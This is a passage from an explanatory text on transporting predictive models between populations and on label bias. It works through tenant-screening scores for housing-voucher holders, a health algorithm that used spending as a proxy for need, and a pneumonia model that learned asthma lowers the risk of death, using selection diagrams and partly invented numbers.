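| Good credit | 10% | 5% | 1% |

The developer trained the score on unsubsidized renters, so it assigns a 15% risk to anyone with poor credit and a 5% risk to anyone with good credit. A landlord with a 10% cut-off therefore rejects the voucher holder with poor credit, whose real risk is 3%, and accepts the unsubsidized renter with good credit, whose real risk is 5%. The score still ranks people correctly within each group, so someone who tested only its ranking of voucher holders would find nothing wrong.

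Moving the cut-off for everyone doesn't help, because two people whose risks differ by a factor of five get the same score. Any cut-off that lets in the voucher holder with poor credit also lets in the unsubsidized renter with poor credit. Adding voucher holders to the training data doesn't help much either, unless the data show who has a voucher. If one in ten tenants with poor credit had one, the score for poor credit would become 0.9 × 15% + 0.1 × 3% = 13.8%, which is a little too low for the nine without a voucher and still far too high for the one with it. A separate cut-off for voucher holders would work. Their real risk is a fifth of the predicted one, so a real risk of 10% corresponds to a score of 50%, but a landlord needs the right-hand column of the table to know this.

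### The diagram

Let C be the credit record, I the tenant's later income, R the share of the rent that the tenant owes, and Y missed rent. Let F be fragility, which nobody measures. It is how easily a person gets into financial trouble, whether through insecure work, poor health, a lack of savings or bad habits with money. The S node represents the difference between unsubsidized renters and voucher holders.

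| Arrow | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|
| F → C | Fragile finances tend to produce a poor credit record |
| F → I | Fragile people are more likely to lose income |
| F → Y | Fragile people miss rent more often, even at the same income and share |
| I → R | The tenant's share depends on income |
| I → Y | People with less money coming in find it harder to pay |
| R → Y | A larger share is harder to pay |
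| S → R | A different rule sets the share for voucher holders |

After the lease begins, I → R operates only among voucher holders, since an ordinary rent stays the same when the tenant loses a job. The arrow still belongs in the diagram because a diagram for two populations should include every arrow that either population needs, as Huitfeldt, Swanson and colleagues (2016) explain in *Effect heterogeneity and variable selection for standardizing causal effects*. There is no arrow from C to Y because we treat the credit record as a sign of trouble, not a cause of it. If poor credit does make it harder to borrow for the rent, adding the arrow would not change anything below, since every analysis conditions on C.

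Conditioning on C alone leaves the path S → R → Y open. In the example, this is why poor credit indicates a 15% risk for one group and 3% for the other.

Adding the tenant's share of the rent (R) to the score removes one bias but introduces another. Conditioning on R blocks S → R → Y, but R is a common effect of the subsidy (S) and income (I), so conditioning on it also opens S → R ← I → Y. Suppose two tenants with poor credit each owe $210 a month. The unsubsidized tenant rents a very cheap room, and there is a 30% chance that this tenant's income has dropped. The voucher holder's income has certainly dropped, because that is why the housing authority cut the share from $420 to $210. If one drop in ten leads to missed rent when the share is this small, the risks are 3% and 10%. A score trained on unsubsidized tenants would therefore underestimate the voucher holder's risk, whereas a score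 based on credit alone overestimated the risk for voucher holders.

Conditioning on C, R and I blocks everything. Income emits the arrow into R on the newly opened path, so holding it fixed closes that path again, along with the longer one that runs through fragility, S → R ← I ← F → Y. Once both tenants are known to have had an income drop, both have a 10% risk. The transport formula is

P*(y|c) = Σr,i P(y|c,r,i) P*(r,i|c),

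where the sum runs over the combinations of share and income. A landlord can't know an applicant's later income, and doesn't have to, because the formula averages over it. For poor credit, it gives 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 0% = 3%. Housing authorities know their tenants' incomes and shares, so matching their files with credit records would provide the second factor without any data on missed rent.

The problem is the first factor, which requires unsubsidized renters who owe $210 after losing income. There can't be many of them in Massachusetts, where rent and utilities for voucher apartments averaged about $1,580 in 2021. Colnet, Josse and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Ratio, odds ratio, risk difference*, note that an analyst without overlap can restrict the target to people the source covers. Here that would leave only voucher holders with unusually large shares, who are not the people in dispute.

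An analyst might instead replace R and I with their ratio, since plenty of unsubsidized renters spend 30% of their income on rent. This assumes that paying $210 out of $700 is as easy as paying $600 out of $2,000. The first is probably harder, because it leaves the tenant $490 for everything else, while the second leaves $1,400.

The formula also requires that there be no arrow from S to Y. If the threat of losing the voucher makes tenants pay more reliably at the same income and share, that arrow exists, and no set of features is enough to make the formula valid.

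### When eligibility depends on income

Housing authorities give vouchers only to people with low incomes, so income arises differently in the two groups. Adding the arrow S → I to represent this difference makes the formula invalid, because income becomes a common effect of S and fragility, and conditioning on it opens the path S → I ← F → Y. Leaving income out doesn't help, because that reopens the path through R and I.

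This is because a low income is often a sign of fragility among renters in general, but is more of an entry requirement among voucher holders. A voucher holder living on a small but steady pension may be in no danger of missing rent. Suppose, with new invented numbers, that half of the tenants with a given credit record are fragile. Among unsubsidized renters, 80% of fragile tenants and 20% of the others have low incomes, so 80% of those with low incomes are fragile. Among voucher holders, 90% of fragile tenants and 90% of the others have low incomes, so only half of those with low incomes are fragile. If fragile tenants miss rent 20% of the time at this income and share, and the others 5% of the time, the risk is 17% for an unsubsidized renter and 12.5% for a voucher holder with the same C, R and I.

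The error could also go the other way. The arrow S → I represents eligibility as a change in how people get their incomes, but a housing authority selects people by the incomes they already have. This tends to pick out fragile people, who would then be more common among voucher holders than among other renters with the same credit. Pearl and Bareinboim call differences that come from how somebody draws a sample "sampling selection bias" and set them aside to study differences that arise naturally, but voucher holders differ from other renters in both ways.

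If who gets a voucher depends only on income at the time of application, recording that income solves the problem. The analyst conditions on it as well, which in practice means comparing voucher holders with renters who qualify for a voucher but don't have one. This comparison would be most convincing where an authority chose among eligible applicants by lottery, and less convincing where the authority had turned people away for bad credit, as SafeRent suggests some do.

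### Outcomes that landlords never see

The most direct remedy is to find out how often voucher holders miss rent. Pearl and Bareinboim call a result "trivially transportable" when data from the target population alone are enough to establish it. The sample needn't be huge. If 6 of 200 voucher holders with poor credit missed rent, their estimated risk would be 3%, and the true risk would very likely lie between 1% and 6%, well below the landlord's cut-off. But a real score has many levels, and sampling 200 tenants in each of 20 bands would require 4,000 tenants.

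A landlord who follows the cut-off can never collect this sample, because rejected applicants have no rent to pay or miss. In the example, every voucher holder the landlord accepts has good credit. The landlord sees 1% of them miss rent and may well conclude that the screening works. The landlord can't learn from these records that only 3% of the rejected voucher holders would have missed rent. More years of data don't help, because rejected applicants are absent from every year's records. Refitting the score to the landlord's own tenants doesn't help either, because the new score has to extrapolate from tenants with good credit to applicants with poor credit.

 

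Landlords do make exceptions, as Corcoran eventually did for Monica Douglas. Exceptions like hers provide some data on how people with poor credit do as tenants, but those outcomes aren't typical of the group. Suppose 1,000 voucher holders with poor credit apply, and 30 of them would miss rent if accepted. If the landlord accepts the 100 with the best references and one of them misses rent, the observed risk is 1%, while the risk among the other 900 is 3.2%.

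Rejected applicants usually rent somewhere else, so their payment records may exist, but with landlords who have lower cut-offs and different buildings. A cleaner method is to accept a random sample of applicants below the cut-off. If 200 voucher holders with poor credit each owed $420 a month and 3% missed one month, the landlord would lose about $2,500. If 15% missed one month, as the score predicts, the loss would be about $12,600. The settlement in *Louis* may also produce some of these records, since landlords who no longer get a score for voucher holders will probably accept some with poor credit.

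### A bound without new outcomes

Suppose a subsidy never causes anyone to miss rent. Huitfeldt, Goldstein and Swanson (2016), in *The choice of effect measure for binary outcomes*, call this kind of assumption monotonicity and stress that it must be judged separately for each outcome. The heart drug amiodarone prevents irregular heartbeats in some people and causes them in others, so its effect on heartbeat is not monotonic. The drug can also scar the lungs, but it is unlikely to prevent scarring in anyone, so the assumption is reasonable for that outcome.

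If S points only to R in the diagram, then without the subsidy, voucher holders would miss rent as often as other renters with the same credit. Monotonicity then puts their actual risk between 0% and 15% with poor credit, and between 0% and 5% with good credit. This partial identification shows that a landlord can safely accept voucher holders with good credit, but it doesn't settle the disputed case of poor credit, where the range includes the 10% cut-off.

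The upper limit fails if voucher holders are more fragile than other renters with the same credit. Rent records from before they received their vouchers would help check this. Monotonicity is plausible but not certain. Someone with an income of $1,400 might use a voucher to rent a $1,600 apartment, lose the voucher over missing paperwork, and then owe rent they would never have taken on without it. The bound can still hold despite a few such cases, because it only requires that the subsidy not raise the average risk at any credit level.

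### A constant risk ratio

A stronger assumption, that the voucher cuts risk by the same ratio at both credit levels, gives a single number. In the example this holds, because the voucher cuts risk to a fifth at each level, from 5% to 1% with good credit and from 15% to 3% with poor credit. A landlord who assumed a constant ratio could estimate it from voucher holders with good credit, who already pass the score, and apply it to those with poor credit. If 10 of 1,000 voucher holders with good credit missed rent, the ratio would be 0.2 and the predicted risk with poor credit would be 0.2 × 15% = 3%. Taking the risks for unsubsidized renters as known, sampling error would give a range of about 1.4% to 5.5% for that prediction. With 2 missed rents among 200 tenants, the range would be about 0.4% to 11%, too wide to decide the case.

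This avoids the problem of missing outcomes, but the answer depends on which measure of the effect stays constant.

| Measure assumed constant | Value with good credit | Predicted risk with poor credit and a voucher |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 0.2 | 3% |
| Odds ratio | 0.19 | 3.3% |
| Risk difference | −4 points | 11% |
| Survival ratio (chance of paying with a voucher, divided by the chance without) | 1.04 | 11.4% |

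All four fit the tenants with good credit equally well, but two of them would keep out the voucher holder with poor credit.

The case for the risk ratio is that the voucher can only help people who would otherwise miss rent. If it enables four in five of them to pay, whatever their credit, and never harms anyone, the risk falls to a fifth of its original level in every population. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2021), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, trace the idea to the biostatistician Mindel Sheps, who recommended in 1958 using the risk ratio for treatments that reduce risk and the survival ratio for treatments that increase it. Penicillin prevents rheumatic fever in people whose infection is susceptible to it, so it should prevent a similar proportion of cases wherever susceptible strains are equally common. It also causes allergic reactions in people prone to them, who are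 a proportion of those who would otherwise have had no reaction, so the survival ratio suits that effect.

There is some evidence that risk ratios can carry over in practice. Colnet and colleagues use data on blood pressure treatment, where the risk ratio for stroke was 0.6 both for patients with a baseline risk of 1.5% and for patients with a baseline risk of 20%. The risk difference was 0.6 percentage points in the first group and 8 percentage points in the second.

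Cinelli and Pearl (2020), in *Generalizing Experimental Results by Leveraging Knowledge of Mechanisms*, test a similar assumption on trials of vitamin A for children. In Aceh, Indonesia, 1.06% of untreated children and 0.78% of treated children died, a ratio of 0.73. In West Java, 4.6% of untreated children died. Assuming that vitamin A kills nobody, they predicted from the Aceh results that 3.3% of treated children in West Java would die, and 3.2% did. A constant risk difference would have given 4.3%. This is one successful prediction with a fairly wide margin of error, but it was a real test because the untreated risks differed by a factor of four.

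If the treatment harms some people, a ratio estimated in one population can be badly wrong in another. In an example by Huitfeldt and colleagues, a treatment prevents 95% of the cases that would otherwise occur and causes the outcome in 1% of everyone else. It doubles the risk in a population whose untreated risk is 0.5%, but cuts it by three quarters in one whose untreated risk is 5%.

Cinelli and Pearl show how to bound the risk without assuming monotonicity. They assume only that the treatment saves the same proportion of would-be cases in both populations and harms the same proportion of everyone else. Their formula gives a risk between 0.9% and 3% for the voucher example, with good credit as the source and poor credit as the target. The risk is 3% if the voucher harms nobody, and 0.9% if it rescues everyone who would have missed rent, so that all the missed rent comes from people it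 harmed. Both are well below 10%, so under this assumption the landlord could accept the applicant without knowing whether vouchers ever do harm.

### Whether selection diagrams can express this

The epidemiologist Anders Huitfeldt thinks the standard theory of transportability ignores this kind of knowledge. In *Effect heterogeneity and external validity in medicine* (2019), he accepts that Pearl and Bareinboim's method is mathematically valid but complains that it "throws the baby out with the bathwater", because it carries over the risk among treated people without using the difference between that risk and the risk among untreated people. The analyst must therefore account for every cause of the outcome that differs between the populations, when it might be enough to account for whatever changes the size of the effect. Suppose a trial finds that homeopathy does nothing for heart disease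 in men. Women's risk of heart disease differs for many reasons that nobody has measured, so S points at the outcome and the analyst can't use the method to conclude anything about women, even that homeopathy does nothing for them.

Huitfeldt's main example is an imaginary trial of Russian roulette. In Russia, 1% of people who don't play die within a year, compared with 18% of those who do. In Norway, where nobody plays, 0.5% die. If the risk ratio is the same in both countries, making everyone in Norway play would raise the death rate there to 9%. If the survival ratio is the same, the rate would rise to about 17%. We can tell that the second figure is closer to the truth without knowing what else Norwegians die of, because five of the revolver's six chambers are empty in both countries.

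Cinelli and Pearl reply that the same conclusion follows from a more detailed structural model. They move the trial to Los Angeles, where 1% die without playing and 17.5% die if they play, and ask about New York, where 5% die without playing. A diagram with only the game, death and S → death rules out transferring the result, so they split the causes of death into poor health, which differs between the cities, and bad luck with the revolver, which doesn't. The two are independent, and a person dies if they are in fatally poor health, or if they play and have bad luck. Given whether someone would have died without playing, their chance of dying if they play is the same in both cities. The predicted death rate in New York for people who play is therefore 5% plus a sixth of the remaining 95%, or 20.8%.

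In a forum post announcing the reply, carlos_cinelli called selection diagrams "indispensable" for thinking about such differences. But the diagram alone doesn't provide the answer. Health is unmeasured, so even the detailed diagram leaves a path open from S to death. The transfer also needs the rule that either cause is enough to kill, which the diagram can't express because its arrows show which causes affect an outcome but not how they combine. Huitfeldt was therefore right that a standard selection diagram can't express the assumption, and Cinelli and Pearl largely agree. Cinelli and Pearl are right that a structural model can express it, and that writing out the model helps show when the assumption fails. Little of the mathematics is still in dispute, and Huitfeldt and colleagues later recommended Cinelli and Pearl's bounds for cases where monotonicity is doubtful.

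Cinelli and Pearl warn of a problem with vitamin A that could also arise with vouchers. If some children die of causes that vitamin A can't affect, the proportion of deaths it prevents depends on how common those causes are, so that proportion no longer carries over from one population to another. Similarly, some tenants may miss rent out of habit rather than because they lost income, which is one way to read the arrow F → Y. A voucher does little about habit. Suppose that all the missed rent among tenants with good credit follows income drops, but that 9 of the 15 percentage points among tenants with poor credit come from habit. The voucher cuts the other 6 points to 1.2, so the risk is 10.2%, just above the cut-off. The landlord's data on tenants with good credit would still give a ratio of 0.2, and therefore a predicted risk of 3%.

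A landlord who accepts voucher holders at several credit levels can check for this, because the ratio should rise as credit gets worse. Another approach is to condition on a marker of the shared tendency, as Huitfeldt and colleagues suggest for a similar problem in which some people are prone to allergic reactions in general. For tenants, the obvious marker is their record of paying rent. An applicant with poor credit and 16 years of rent paid on time is unlikely to be a habitual non-payer, so a ratio estimated from tenants with good credit is more likely to hold for that applicant than for one with no rental history.

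## Health care spending used as a measure of medical need

Medical need is hard to record, so developers of health scores often use something easier to count, such as the cost of a patient's care, as the label, which is the outcome a model is trained to predict. If one group gets less care than another for the same illness, a given cost indicates more need in that group. A score can then predict cost correctly for everyone and still underestimate how sick the group that gets less care is.

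### A score for choosing patients

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, found this fault in a commercial algorithm that affected millions of patients in the United States. Health systems used it to choose patients for "high-risk care management" programs, which offer people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. The programs are expensive, and health systems assume that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. The algorithm predicts a patient's total medical costs for the coming year using the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, along with age and sex but not race.

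Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary care patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile of the score for its program. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the program would help. The researchers had medical records as well as claims, so they could compare the scores with both the costs and the illnesses that followed.

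| Patients with the same score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was therefore well calibrated for cost in both groups, but at the threshold for automatic enrollment, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than White patients. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure and cholesterol, and more severe diabetes, anemia and kidney failure. The program could have distorted this comparison by improving enrollees' health, but several checks ruled out a large effect.

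Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Their average cost was still higher, at $8,442 compared with $7,540, because they were sicker, so average spending alone would not have revealed a problem. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several causes for the lower spending at a given level of illness. Poorer patients may lack transport or time off work, for example, and some Black patients distrust the health system. Doctors may also treat Black patients differently.

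To estimate how much this mattered, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients just above a threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the threshold at the 97th percentile, the proportion of Black patients above it rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. A real score could not fully achieve this, because the simulation uses illnesses from the year that the score has to predict.

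### How a score can be right about cost and wrong about need

In the selection diagram, need and S both have arrows to spending. S here represents the difference between White and Black patients, so its arrow means that the way spending is determined can differ between the groups. Cost predictions can still succeed in both groups, as an invented example shows, although one would expect this difference to make them fail in one.

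| | Chronic conditions | Spending per condition | Spending last year | Spending next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient in group A | 4 | $2,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 |
| Patient in group B | 5 | $1,600 | $8,000 | $8,000 |

A score based on last year's spending correctly predicts $8,000 for both patients, although the patient in group B is sicker. Last year's spending is a common effect of need and S, so among people with the same past spending, need depends on the group. People in group B with this record have more conditions, but each condition leads to less spending, and the two differences cancel. The real algorithm used many other features, so the differences were not guaranteed to cancel exactly, but in the hospital data they nearly did.

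Records from the target population would not help here, although they would have solved the landlord's problem in the voucher case. A cost model trained only on group B would still predict $8,000 for group B's patient. Adding race as a feature could make the problem worse. Black patients tend to cost less than other patients with the same diagnoses, so a model trained to predict cost accurately would tend to lower their scores.

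*Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) illustrates this limit with a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed a patient with diabetes, using age, body mass index and race or ethnicity. When its predictions are compared with a label that also counts cases found by a blood test, the model underestimates risk in every group, especially for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients.

### A second measure of need

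An auditor who has only scores and costs cannot detect the fault. The spending records in the example would look the same if both patients had four conditions and received $2,000 of care per condition, so the auditor cannot determine need from cost records, however many they collect. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity check would have approved cost as a reliable, well-measured label.

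What can reveal the fault is a second measure of need, provided that it relates to need in the same way in both groups. If N is need and M is the second measure, the condition is

P*(m|n) = P(m|n).

Psychologists developed the concept of measurement invariance for tests of traits that nobody can observe directly, such as ability. A test of ability is invariant if people with the same ability have the same chance of each result whatever group they belong to. In a selection diagram, a measure of need is invariant if need causes it and every path from S to the measure goes through need. Meredith (1993) argued in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance* that fair hiring and admissions tests require a strict form of invariance. Health care spending fails the condition because equally sick patients in different groups cost different amounts.

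An auditor who checks a risk score against a second measure of need has to assume that this measure reflects need equally well in both groups. *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022) states this assumption explicitly when it compares a model's "normal" labels for X-rays with other signs of illness, including later deaths. The assumption is doubtful for Obermeyer and colleagues' main measure, the number of chronic conditions. A condition enters the record only if a doctor diagnoses it, and Black patients at the hospital had fewer outpatient visits. If doctors missed more of their illnesses, the true gap in need was larger than the measured one.

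Blood pressure readings and laboratory tests depend less on a doctor's judgment, but HbA1c, the diabetes measure from the first section, may not mean the same thing in every ethnic group. The measures have different weaknesses, so their agreement is stronger evidence than any one of them would be alone.

Boeschoten, van Kesteren and colleagues (2020), in *Fair inference on error-prone outcomes*, object to replacing cost with any single measure, because removing the bias from one measure does not remove it from the others. They treat health as an unmeasured variable that causes eight recorded ones, including blood pressure, chronic conditions and cost, and estimate it from all eight. Using data released with the original study, they found that care for White patients cost 21.9% more than care for equally healthy Black patients. Scores based on this estimate of health removed much of the racial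 gap in chronic conditions.

The number of chronic conditions also failed the paper's test of invariance. The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the difference, but the estimate has the same sign as the one for cost. This suggests that doctors record more conditions for White patients at the same level of health.

To test one measure for a difference between groups, this method has to assume that at least some of the others have no such difference, yet Boeschoten and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in all eight. If every measure understated Black patients' illness to a similar degree, the model would overestimate their health. When so little is known about how a measure depends on need, Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, recommend varying the assumptions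 to see how much the predictions change.

### Measurement invariance and equal prediction

Measurement invariance holds when the chance of a measurement given a person's need, P(m|n), is the same in every group. Equal prediction, which psychologists call prediction invariance, holds when the chance of a level of need given the measurement, P(n|m), is the same in every group. If two groups differ in average need, an imperfect measure usually cannot satisfy both conditions.

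The diagnostic test in the first section shows why. The test was measurement invariant because its accuracy among the sick and among the healthy was the same everywhere. But a positive result meant a much lower chance of disease where few patients were sick. For a positive result to mean the same chance of disease in both places, the test's accuracy among the sick or the healthy would have to differ between them.

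Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts (2008), in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance*, found a similar conflict between measurement invariance and equal error rates. In the group with the higher average, an invariant test with a single cut-off generally identifies a larger proportion of the people it is meant to identify. Heesen and Romeijn (2022) corrected and generalized these results in *Measurement Invariance, Selection Invariance, and Fair Selection Revisited*.

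For the health algorithm, the measure an auditor uses to check the score should be measurement invariant, while the score itself should predict need equally well for both groups. Even a score trained on a perfect record of need might not do so. Black patients at the hospital were sicker on average, with 1.9 chronic conditions compared with 1.2 for White patients. If the features describe health imperfectly and leave out race, Black patients may still be sicker than White patients with the same score. Part of the gap that Obermeyer and colleagues found could therefore remain whatever label the score is trained on.

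### Changing the label

Obermeyer and colleagues tested how much the label matters by training three new models that differed only in what they predicted: total costs, avoidable costs (those from emergency visits and hospitalizations), or the number of active chronic conditions. None of the models used race. They tested the models on the third of the data they had held back from training.

| Label | Total costs captured | Avoidable costs captured | Chronic conditions captured | Black patients in the top group |
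|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The top group is the patients at or above the 97th percentile of each model's score, and "captured" means their share of all costs or conditions. The proportion of Black patients in the top group nearly doubles between the first row and the last, even though the models capture fairly similar shares and a developer could defend any of them on that basis.

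The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the manufacturer then trained the algorithm on a label that combined health with cost, keeping the same features and training process, and the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. The remaining excess may be due to the cost still in the label, or to the difference in average need, which changing the label would not remove.

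A developer who has no better label can still choose features more carefully. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) trained two models to predict cost on the released data, which are synthetic but imitate the original records. One model used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographics. The smaller model selected more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases, at every program size, and it also selected more Black patients.

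Among patients with the same current health, past spending partly reflects how easily they get care, which helps predict their future costs but is less useful for predicting their future illness. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, developers should drop a feature if, given the other features, its correlations with the label and the true outcome have opposite signs. To apply this rule, developers need some knowledge of the true outcome, or at least a defensible assumption about it.

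### The company's defense

The algorithm belonged to Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. According to Healthcare Finance News, Optum called the study's conclusions misleading because the cost model was "just one of many data elements" that health systems were meant to use to select patients. In a report in the AI Incident Database, the company added that the most important of these was the doctor's expertise.

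Doctors at this hospital corrected very little of the score's bias when deciding whom to enroll. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. If the hospital had enrolled the same number of people at random within each percentile of the score, the Black share would have been 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Choosing the people with the most predicted chronic conditions within each percentile would have raised that share to 26.9%.

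In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, telling it to show that the algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it. The Star Tribune's *Regulators probe racial bias with UnitedHealth algorithm* quotes the company's reply that the model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do". The reply is accurate, and would be a good defense if the programs existed only to find expensive patients. Obermeyer and colleagues accept that the programs are partly meant to save money, but point out that they work mainly by preventing medical crises and that they increase spending on primary care and home health care. Even a health system that cared only about savings would therefore have reason to predict avoidable costs instead of total costs.

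### Later work on labels

Similar problems affect other medical scores. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) point out that the Framingham Risk Score predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure, which is more common among Black people. When used to measure general cardiovascular risk, the score could therefore miss more of Black people's risk than other people's. The American Heart Association's newer PREVENT equations include heart failure. Coots and colleagues conclude that developers can fix or prevent label bias in at least some cases by more carefully choosing the outcome a score predicts.

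*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) also separates illness from cost. It uses the example of an outcome with two components, a patient's number of chronic illnesses and the cost of their care, so an analyst can judge a score's accuracy on illness directly.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care Datasets* (2025) presents AEquity, a method for comparing labels using small samples. It reports that 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, were enough to identify the least biased of three labels (total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions). Developers could therefore avoid training a full model for each label. The method cannot show that the chosen label measures need equally in both groups, because all three labels depend partly on the care patients were able to get.

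## Asthma as an apparent protection against death from pneumonia

Hospitals record deaths reliably, so a score that predicts death avoids the problem of using health care spending as a label. But a patient's risk of death also depends on treatment, which doctors choose using many of the same facts that go into the score. In the 1990s, models trained on the records of pneumonia patients predicted a lower risk of death for people with asthma than for people without it. Patients with asthma in those records did die less often, but doctors who relied on the predictions to decide whom to send home would have put people with asthma in danger.

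### The pneumonia study

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) wanted to identify as many pneumonia patients as possible whom doctors could safely treat at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable. They had records of 14,199 adults from 78 American hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Each record listed 46 findings from the start of the stay, such as age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. They trained eight kinds of model on 9,847 patients and tested them on the rest, and all eight did about equally well. Among the 30% of patients each model predicted were most likely to survive, fewer than 1.5% died.

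Everyone in the data was in hospital, though, and the aim was to decide who could stay at home. Cooper and colleagues therefore explicitly assumed that a patient with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) also stated this assumption in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, where they applied a program that learns if-then rules to the same patients. The assumption fails for anyone whose risk is low because of hospital care.

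Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) later reported in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that a rule-learning program, trained on one of the project's data sets, had produced a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Their explanation is that doctors usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, but the researchers decided against using them on patients and chose logistic regression instead. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see and change its weight on asthma. Nobody could tell what else needed fixing in the neural networks. For example, the networks might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk, if pregnant women also got more aggressive treatment.

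The pattern is well supported, since Caruana and colleagues found it again when they trained a newer model on the same 14,199 patients. The evidence for the explanation is weaker, because none of the 46 findings is about treatment, and the 1997 paper, which Caruana coauthored, doesn't mention the asthma rule. In slides for a talk, Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner, which would also lower their death rate, even in a hospital with a different policy on intensive care.

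The newer model adds up a separate curve for each feature, plus a few terms for pairs of features, so a person can inspect every part of it. It was slightly more accurate than logistic regression (AUC 0.857 versus 0.843). It showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower risk, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients, too, got earlier or more aggressive care.

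Some features also depended on doctors' decisions about which tests to order. The database recorded a blood test as normal if nobody had done it, and patients with no recorded result for blood urea nitrogen, a sign of kidney trouble, had a lower risk. Doctors probably didn't order the test for patients who looked well. In a hospital that tested everyone, a "normal" result would no longer reflect that judgment, so it could indicate a different level of risk even if the disease were the same.

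### How the sign flips

In the selection diagram, asthma affects death both directly and through treatment. S points to treatment because hospitals differ in which patients they send to intensive care. Conditioning on asthma leaves the path S → treatment → death open. The following numbers are invented.

| | Risk of death with ordinary care | Risk with intensive care | Share given intensive care in the source | Risk in the source |
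|---|---|---|---|---|
| No asthma | 12% | 4% | 10% | 11.2% |
| Asthma | 18% | 6% | 90% | 7.2% |

Asthma raises the risk of death by half under either kind of care, but patients with asthma die less often in the source population because nearly all of them get intensive care. In a hospital that gives intensive care to 10% of patients, whether or not they have asthma, the risk is 16.8% with asthma and still 11.2% without it. If the policy for other patients stays the same, patients with asthma die more often than others once fewer than about 57% of them get intensive care.

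Whether the model is wrong therefore depends on its use. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unedited model is correct for a health insurer but needs repair before doctors use it to guide treatment. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under the care they usually get, so there is no arrow from S to treatment. A doctor deciding whether to send a patient home wants to know what would happen under different care.

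Caruana and colleagues suggest repairing the model by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. In the example, deleting it would give asthma patients roughly the average risk, about 11%, although their risk with ordinary care is 18%. Redrawing it could give the right risk, but someone has to supply that number, and it can't come from data that don't record treatment.

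### The surgery estimator

Developers often know which mechanism will differ between hospitals but not how. *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2019) proposes a way to build a prediction that doesn't depend on that mechanism, without any data from the target hospital. The paper calls such a prediction stable.

Their example is a model that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. Smoking, which the data don't record, causes cancer and also leads doctors to prescribe aspirin, because smokers are prone to heart disease. Cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. Hospitals differ in how they prescribe aspirin, so S points at aspirin. Conditioning on aspirin opens the path S → aspirin ← smoking → cancer, and so does conditioning on chest pain, because aspirin affects pain. The only stable model therefore uses neither feature and gives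 every patient the same risk.

The surgery estimator makes use of both features in these steps:

1. Draw the selection diagram and mark every variable that S points at. Here that is aspirin.
2. Write the joint distribution of the variables as a product of their mechanisms, and delete the marked ones. This amounts to imagining that an experimenter gave each patient the aspirin, or lack of it, that the record shows. In the graph, it removes the arrows into aspirin, including the one from S.
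3. Check whether the source data are enough to compute the resulting distribution. An existing procedure, the ID algorithm, returns a formula if there is one.
4. Repeat this for every subset of the remaining features, since a smaller set may work where the full set does not. Keep the version with the lowest error on source data held back from training.

For the cancer example, the result is

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) P(pain | cancer, aspirin),

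where ∝ means that the probabilities of cancer and no cancer still have to be scaled to add up to 1. The formula uses the effect of aspirin on pain but ignores what aspirin suggests about smoking.

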